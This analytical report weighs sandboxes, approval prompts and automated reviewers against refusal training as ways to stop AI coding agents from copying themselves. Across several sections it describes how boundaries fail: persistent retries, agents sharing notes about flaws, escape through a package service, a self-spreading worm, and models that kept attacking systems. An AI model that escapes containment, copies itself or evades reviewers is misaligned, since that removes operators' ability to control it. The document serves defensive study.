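Limits on an agent's access can block legitimate work as well as self-copying. Developers have to deal with failed tasks and interruptions, and spend time setting up the limits. This burden is now fairly small for someone who mostly fixes bugs. It is much larger for someone who manages servers or trains models, because those jobs require nearly everything an agent would need to copy itself.

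### Tasks that fail

CaMeL, which plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, reduces task completion the most. In *Kairos* (2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while an agent with CaMeL completed fewer than half. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL and Progent on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Agents completed 29 tasks with CaMeL (30 percent) and 59 with Progent (61 percent).

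The SecureClaw comparison did not include an undefended agent, so it is unclear how many of the agent's 38 failures with Progent were due to Progent. The comparison also used adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, which may have lowered their scores. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the agent's task success on AgentDojo, and *Kairos* also found little loss. Progent therefore probably causes few task failures, but both systems make the agent more expensive to run. *CapLite* (2026) measured 28,000 tokens per AgentDojo task for an undefended agent, 63,400 with Progent and 93,700 with CaMeL.

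Agents complete more tasks when software applies restrictions to each call than when it removes whole tools at the start. *NOMOS* (2026) compared the two approaches on one set of AgentDojo tasks. Choosing the permitted tools once per task cut success from 79.2 to 58.3 percent, because it sometimes removed a tool that the task needed. Checking each call against written rules lowered success by 8.3 percentage points. Each condition had only 48 runs, so these drops amount to ten runs and four runs.

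Open-ended tasks are harder for all these defences. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark where the agent has to adapt as it goes, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks, and every defence added to it sharply reduced that share. Kairos's open-ended tests excluded CaMeL because CaMeL fixes its program in advance. Fixing the program in advance would be a serious handicap in debugging, where the next command usually depends on the last error message.

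None of these figures measures coding directly, and they probably overstate how much preventing copying would hinder a bug fix. A defence against planted instructions has to check every call that outside text might have influenced, whereas a rule against copying can focus on a few actions that a bug fix rarely needs, such as starting a server or creating a credential.

### Why approval prompts wear out

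The traditional alternative to blocking an agent's action is to ask the user for approval. Sandboxes reduce these requests because an agent can work freely inside a boundary and has to ask only before crossing it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic's customers may work differently from its engineers, so the percentage may differ for them, but they should also see fewer prompts.

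Users approve 93 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99 percent of real requests and still rejects most dangerous ones in tests.

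Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace the prompts. Even with these caveats, the prompts were a very weak control.

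Human approval would be even weaker against agents that launch other agents. In Takashita's branching model, if reviewers approved 86 percent of launches, the rate at which the testers approved dangerous commands, two requests per agent would be enough for the population to grow. Agents can also repeat a refused request, and one approval from a tired reviewer is enough to allow the launch.

Users also can't judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 where the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. A project's set-up script can contain anything, including a harness, even though the request to run it looks routine.

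Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful about approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents scrutinized internet access and connections to outside tools the least. Those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they fit Anthropic's experiment.

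Frequent prompts also push people to remove the boundary. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff let Codex run any Python command outside the sandbox. One user's configuration, presumably set up to avoid the prompts, always allowed Codex to start a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, which in effect approved every future copy of the harness in advance.

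### Automated reviewers

Both companies now offer a second model that answers most approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which the sandbox contained 9,280. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI bases its claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions on these figures.

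In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee and isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. The reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not detect a copy running inside.

Claude Code's auto mode sends more actions to its classifier, including shell commands and subagent launches. Under the default rules, the classifier should also block scheduled jobs and changes to the agent's own permissions, either of which could help a copy persist. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true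 miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

These reviewers are clearly better than a person clicking through prompts, and they take up very little of developers' time. But they are models, and they still miss dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A launch that looks like routine scaling could get past the classifier in the same way.

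### What the products do by default

Codex and Claude Code are two of the most popular agents in Wu and colleagues' survey. Codex's sandbox is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code users have to switch theirs on, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Claude Code, as installed | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
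|---|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders, except version history and agent settings | Any that the user can change | Project and temporary folders, except protected paths |
| Network access for commands | Off | Any that the user has | Through a proxy, with a list of allowed sites that starts empty |
| Who reviews actions that need approval | The user, unless they choose automatic review | A classifier on Pro, Max and Team plans | The same classifier |

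Claude Code's sandbox leaves two gaps that could help an agent copy itself. By default, a sandboxed command can still read most of the machine, including files that hold cloud keys, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment. The agent's file and web tools also run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. If an operator allows access to a cloud provider's address, the agent may then have everything it needs to copy itself there, since it could already read the key.

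Codex's cloud version handles secrets better. It installs a project's dependencies in a set-up phase with network access. Before the agent starts, it removes the configured secrets and, by default, disconnects the network. The developer loses little, because most projects need the network mainly during installation.

OpenAI has continued to tighten restrictions in the local version. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that an August release blocked the use of credentials in repositories that the user has not marked as trusted, and added a simple option to turn on automatic review. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI later removed a popular shortcut for running without approval prompts. Many build jobs had used that shortcut and had to be edited to work with the safer default.

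### Set-up effort

A basic sandbox takes minutes to set up. On Linux, Anthropic asks users to install two packages. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that start a separate Linux sandbox with two commands and give the agent only the folders and sites the user lists. Virtual machines provide stronger isolation, and NVIDIA considers their overhead often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

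Maintenance takes longer when agents are sandboxed. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs network or host access weakens the isolation. A team that adds a database, a private package registry and a design tool has to write three more exceptions. Hardly anyone publishes the hours this takes, so the extra time is the least certain of the drawbacks.

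At a large company, one team can maintain the list of allowed network destinations for everyone, while a freelancer has to do it alone or accept the defaults. OpenAI, for example, requires its staff to run Codex in the sandbox and manages the network rules centrally, allowing expected destinations and asking for approval of unfamiliar ones.

### Eight jobs and what they need

How much the limits hinder an agent's work depends mostly on how far that work requires the same things a lasting copy would need. The table lists what each job requires beyond a sandbox and the harness's own connection to its model. Only the model's weights count as something to copy, because an agent can write a small harness during any job that lets it create files.

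| Job | Something to copy | A machine | Credentials | A network path | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a test | – | – | – | – | – |
| Install a package | – | – | – | Package mirror | – |
| Read documentation | – | – | – | Listed sites or a search cache | – |
| Open a pull request | – | – | One repository | Code host | A branch |
| Run subagents | – | Share of the current one | Share of the parent's model access | – | – |
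| Deploy a preview | – | Preview host | Deployment token | Preview host | Runs after the session |
| Manage cloud servers | – | New servers | Cloud key | Cloud provider and servers | Runs indefinitely |
| Train or serve a model | Weights | GPU servers | Storage and cluster keys | Storage and other servers | Days to months |

The first three jobs need at most a narrow network path. Opening a pull request involves three needs, each in a very limited form, and a broker can handle the credential. The main danger is still the build job that the request may start. A developer who does only these four jobs can work under almost every limit in this comparison and rarely notice.

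Subagents are already copies, so the useful limit is on their number. A preview deployment, which puts a new version of a website online for colleagues to look at, needs four of the five things. Its risk depends on the host. A host that only serves web pages is of little use to a copy, but one that runs any program the developer uploads is close to a rented server.

The last two jobs require the access that the limits are meant to block. An agent that manages servers has to be able to start one, and an agent that deploys a model has to start a working instance of it. A blanket rule against copying would forbid both jobs, and refusal training has the same problem.

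Suppose two developers each have an agent that takes 500 actions a day and asks a person before crossing the boundary. The first developer fixes bugs, and 7.2 percent of the agent's actions cross the boundary, as in OpenAI's snapshot. At ten seconds each, those 36 prompts take six minutes a day. The second manages servers, and half of the agent's actions cross the boundary, so the developer gets 250 prompts, which take about 42 minutes. If attention fades as it did in Anthropic's experiment, the second developer will also catch only one dangerous command in twenty for most of the day, in the job where a mistake could start a server.

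### Making the expensive jobs cheaper

A separate environment lets an agent do a risky job with fewer interruptions. A company could give its infrastructure agent its own cloud account, without access to production data or permission to create accounts. The agent could then start and stop test servers freely, and deleting the account's contents would remove any copies inside it. The 84 percent fall in permission prompts supports the general idea, but it was measured in sandboxes for ordinary coding. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for cloud administration.

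Quotas on instances interrupt no one until the agent reaches the limit, but any unused quota leaves room for extra copies. If a service needs 4 servers at night and 12 at its busiest, a quota of 15 leaves room for 11 copies at night and 3 at the busiest time. A quota that follows the expected load would leave less room, but it would cause failures when the forecast is wrong. Teams can also give the agent its own quota, separate from the one for the service it manages. The benefit of quotas is easy to calculate, but no one has measured how often they delay legitimate work.

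Granting access per task has better evidence, since Progent seldom had to widen an agent's permissions on AgentDojo. The NOMOS results show the danger of granting access too coarsely. For server work, this suggests granting permission for a specific action, such as starting up to two servers of a given size in the next hour, and letting it expire afterwards. This extrapolates from office tasks, and server work may need more frequent permission changes.

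Operators can also require human approval for the few actions that supply a new machine or credential. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, works roughly like this in its intermediate mode. The agent edits files in the user's project without asking, but it always needs confirmation to submit a computing job, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. The paper doesn't measure whether users catch bad submissions.

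Showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make them good reviewers, since even fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about one dangerous command in six. The prompt's content probably matters as much. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections must be about coding choices rather than safety, but they show that people read plans. A request to start machines could also be presented as a plan, listing the number of machines, the hourly price, the credentials they will hold and when they will shut down.

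## The argument for putting infrastructure first, premise by premise

An operator with a month to spend on preventing unsanctioned copies could tighten the agents' sandbox or look for a model that refuses more reliably. The case for starting with the sandbox has five premises:

1. A refusal is a tendency, and nobody can guarantee it.
2. A boundary does not depend on what the model wants.
3. A copy needs resources that the agent's environment controls.
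4. The boundary withstands the agent's ability.
5. Ordinary coding does not need those resources.

If all five premises hold, the operator should limit access first and treat the model's refusals as a backup. The first premise is sound. The other four hold only in narrower versions, and the third fails completely when the operator wants the agent to copy itself.

### Refusals are tendencies

Training only makes refusal more likely, so a developer can at best estimate how often a model will fail to refuse. Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a model tries to copy itself in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no attempt in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would therefore need about 300,000 test sessions without an attempt. The developer would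 have to repeat these tests for each new model.

The model would also have to behave the same way in tests as it does in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

One objection is that human honesty is also only a tendency, yet companies still give their staff keys. Current models may even compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned and would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human.

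But ten employees are unlikely to share the same blind spot, whereas a model runs in millions of sessions with the same weights and may repeat the same mistake in all of them. Companies also limit what trusted staff can do, for example by requiring two people to approve a large payment. And evhub remains very worried about future models. The premise still holds, but it shows only that refusals need a backup, and boundaries need one too.

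### Inclination decides how hard an agent pushes

A firewall that blocks an address blocks it for careful and reckless agents alike. Operators can also test a boundary more easily than an agent's tendency to copy itself, because they can order an agent to attack the boundary instead of waiting for a rare spontaneous attempt. If about 300 attacks all failed, operators could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the boundary fails less than once in 100 attacks of that kind.

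The weakness is in the words "of that kind". An agent that gives up after one refused connection tests one rule, while an agent that keeps trying all day may test thousands. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, ten tries have a 9.6 percent chance and a hundred have 63 percent. The same boundary is therefore much weaker against a persistent agent. OpenAI found that a production harness and prompt could cut break-ins more than 100-fold, which suggests that inclination varies this much in practice.

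The premise therefore holds for a single request but not for a whole session. Training and infrastructure can both reduce the number of tries. If the harness ends a session after ten blocked attempts to cross the boundary, even the most determined agent in this example has a 9.6 percent chance of crossing it. The operator would have to not count innocent failures, such as a request for a package that the mirror doesn't hold, or the rule would end a lot of ordinary work.

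Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. The plan is to first make an AI follow instructions on "safe inputs", where it could not successfully go rogue, and it aims for motivations that also hold where the AI could. Boundaries make more inputs safe in this sense, so developers can watch for attempts to go rogue on them and train against those attempts before a failure does any harm. A model may still behave differently once it finds a real way out, which is the case Carlsmith most wants to solve.

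### Who controls what a copy needs

The main reason to expect least privilege to work is that a cooperative operator supplies the agent's machine, credentials and network connection, and can therefore withhold whatever a copy would need. This works only if the operator knows about every resource the agent can reach, including those that are unavailable when the operator checks.

Takashita calculates the chance that an inspection will catch an intermittent connection. If the connection opens in one period out of *T*, and the operator watches *w* consecutive periods from a random start, the chance of seeing it is *w*/*T*. A package mirror that connects to the internet for one hour a day would pass 23 out of 24 one-hour checks. Real networks also change, though by less. In monthly records of the internet's main connections from September 2024 to September 2026, separating two halves of the network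 for the whole period would have meant blocking 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links as one snapshot showed. Takashita concludes that operators should base containment on the paths that exist rather than the behaviour they have observed. For a sandbox, this means checking the rules that permit connections as well as the log of connections made.

All of this assumes that the operator wants to contain the agent. Someone who wants an open model to spread will run it on their own machines without a sandbox and supply the credentials and network connection. The model's refusals also offer little protection, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, a person who controls the software around a model can automatically reword requests until it complies, without altering the weights. They conclude that even perfect controls run by model companies would be irrelevant to a worm like theirs. To demonstrate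 this, they barred the worm from using any model-service keys or cloud accounts it might have stolen.

Protection then depends on the machines that the copies try to enter. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, checking every request, including those from inside the network, removing unneeded software and patching quickly. Their test network had none of the usual defences. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or an active firewall. Only 44 percent of individual break-in attempts succeeded, but a machine was not safe after one failed attempt, because other copies retried the difficult ones.

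The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Defenders would have had time to notice it, especially since the researchers had given it no way to hide. A future attacker could add one, and faster hardware would make the worm spread faster.

Cloud providers can also help by limiting how many GPU servers a new customer can start and by closing accounts used to attack other people's machines. They can do much less about hardware that the attacker owns, or about a worm that runs on hijacked machines, since it doesn't need to open an account.

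The third premise, that the environment controls what a copy needs, therefore holds only if the environment's operator is trying to prevent copies. That still covers mistakes by agents, misleading text planted by strangers, and models that try to escape on their own, but it excludes deliberate attackers. Refusal training does no better than a sandbox against an attacker with an open model. If the attacker uses a hosted model, a sandbox on the attacker's own machine offers no protection, but a model trained to refuse can still do so, and its developer can close the account.

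### Boundaries against agents that find new flaws

The best support for the fourth premise is that an agent can't exploit a resource that doesn't exist. It can look for a flaw in a firewall, but it can't steal a cloud key that nobody issued. Some guarded boundaries have also held. For example, OpenAI's network rules blocked direct connections from an agent that had full control of its virtual machine.

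That agent then escaped through a flaw in the package service. Agents now find flaws that no human had reported, so an operator can no longer assume that a fully patched boundary will hold. OpenAI advises organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust. It warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into a route that nobody would notice when assessing each weakness separately. Boundaries also weaken without an attack, because several unrelated changes over a few days can open a gap that none would have opened alone.

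OpenAI's answer is to protect each asset with several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them, and to have its own AI agents repeatedly try to break them. It also plans tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These measures support a weaker premise, that the boundary rarely fails and somebody notices in time when it does.

Even the weaker premise needs regular testing against newer models. On AISI's hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so 300 failed attacks by the older model would have been poor evidence about the newer one. Operators have to test both boundaries and refusals again for each new model, which removes part of the advantage boundaries seemed to have, although boundaries still need far fewer tests.

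### Coding work that needs the same resources

The fifth premise holds for fixing bugs, reading documentation and opening pull requests, but the comparison of eight jobs showed that it fails for managing servers and for training or serving models. Developers may give agents more server and model work as the agents improve, so the premise could become less true.

Separate accounts can contain such jobs without forbidding them. A harder problem is that people switch off limits that get in their way. A slightly looser default that nearly everyone keeps can therefore prevent more copies than a strict one that many disable.

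### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose developers run 10 million coding sessions, an agent tries to make an unsanctioned copy in one session per 100,000, and the boundary fails once in 100 attempts. That gives about 100 attempts and, on average, one copy. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Nobody has measured either rate in real coding work, but the example shows how the result depends on them. Halving either rate would halve the expected number of copies.

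| Change to the starting figures | Attempts | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million sessions | 1,000 | 10 |
| One attempt per million sessions | 10 | 0.1 |
| Boundary fails once in 1,000 attempts | 100 | 0.1 |
| Boundary fails once in 10 attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Ten separate tries in each attempt | 100 | 9.6 |
| 1 percent of sessions have no boundary | 100 | 2 |
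| 25 percent of sessions have no boundary | 100 | 26 |

Making attempts ten times rarer prevents as many copies as making the boundary ten times stronger, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to put infrastructure first. The case for infrastructure is stronger when hostile people are involved. If they planted persuasive instructions in 1,000 of the 10 million sessions, attempts would rise from 100 to 1,100 and copies from 1 to 11. The model would make no more unprompted attempts than before, and only the boundary would limit the damage.

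The last two rows are the most useful for an operator. If 1 percent of sessions run without the sandbox, they produce as many copies as the other 99 percent combined. Once about a tenth of sessions run without it, strengthening the sandbox further barely reduces the total, and the operator would do better to find out why people are working outside it.

The table also includes only copies that the original agents make. If each copy makes *m* further copies on average, and *m* is below 1, each copy in the table leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *m*) copies, including itself. That total is 2 at *m* = 0.5 and 10 at *m* = 0.9.

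### When agents share a flaw

So far the calculation has treated the attempts as independent. Suppose instead that the 100 attempts happen one after another, and that the first agent to get through leaves a note explaining how. Every later agent reads the note and succeeds. The first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and the second has almost 2 percent, because it succeeds if either agent finds the flaw. The hundredth attempt has a 63 percent chance. Adding up all 100 chances gives an average of about 37 copies instead of one.

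The chance of at least one copy is still 63 percent, since sharing does not help the first agent. Sharing increases the number of copies after the first, but an operator who closed each flaw within ten attempts of its discovery would limit the total to 11 copies per flaw.

Agents can also use notes to recruit others that would never have tried alone, as happened in the July attack. If the successful agent's note reached 1,000 such agents and 900 of them acted on it, the average would rise from 37 copies to about 600. The original estimate of one attempt per 100,000 sessions would then be far too low, because it covers only agents working alone. Keeping agents from communicating through shared services protects both the boundary and the models' refusals.

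Attempts can succeed or fail together even if agents never communicate. "Fails once in 100 attempts" might mean a 1 percent chance that the sandbox software has a flaw every agent can find. Across 100 attempts, the average is still one copy, but with a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 100. Widely used products are partly in this position, because millions of sessions depend on the same code and default settings, though this also means one update can fix all of them.

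The same problem reduces the value of extra layers. If two independent boundaries each fail in one attempt per 100, both will fail together in one per 10,000, for an average of 0.01 copies over 100 attempts. Now suppose that both allow traffic to the same package service, and that an agent uses it to get past both in one attempt per 1,000. The average rises to about 0.11 copies, almost all of it from the shared service. Strengthening either boundary would hardly help while both still allowed that traffic.

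### Who relies on what

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a split over this year's events at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions, and their remedy is enforcement outside the model. The AI safety community has mostly seen a failure of alignment (the models had the wrong goals or values) and expects alignment to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

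Kapoor and Narayanan largely side with the security practitioners. They think further investment in control would probably achieve more than further investment in alignment, and that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They don't consider control a solved problem, though, and they want more research, better tools and changes in how companies are run. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This slightly helps the case for trained values, which are still present when a company has neglected its sandbox.

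OpenAI is investing in both infrastructure and training. Alongside its new isolation layers, it is adding pretraining material about destructive actions and unauthorised access. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the aim is to give safe behaviour a stronger foundation before later training begins.

Anthropic's case for low risk relies more on the models themselves. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. Sandboxing and monitoring come second. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from kinds of misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour. In that worst case, its argument depends mostly on the training having worked and the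 models' abilities being limited.

Anthropic has also blamed infrastructure when things went wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's break-ins to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. There was a misconfiguration, which explains why Claude could reach those systems but not why it kept attacking after recognising that one of them was real.

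In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

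The October review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It covers catastrophic harm in general, of which self-copying is only one possible part. METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

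Jurkovic and colleagues support the first premise, since they would not rely on alignment training, but they don't consider Anthropic's existing safeguards an adequate substitute. Models' limited ability is the protection most likely to disappear, because developers are working to make models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
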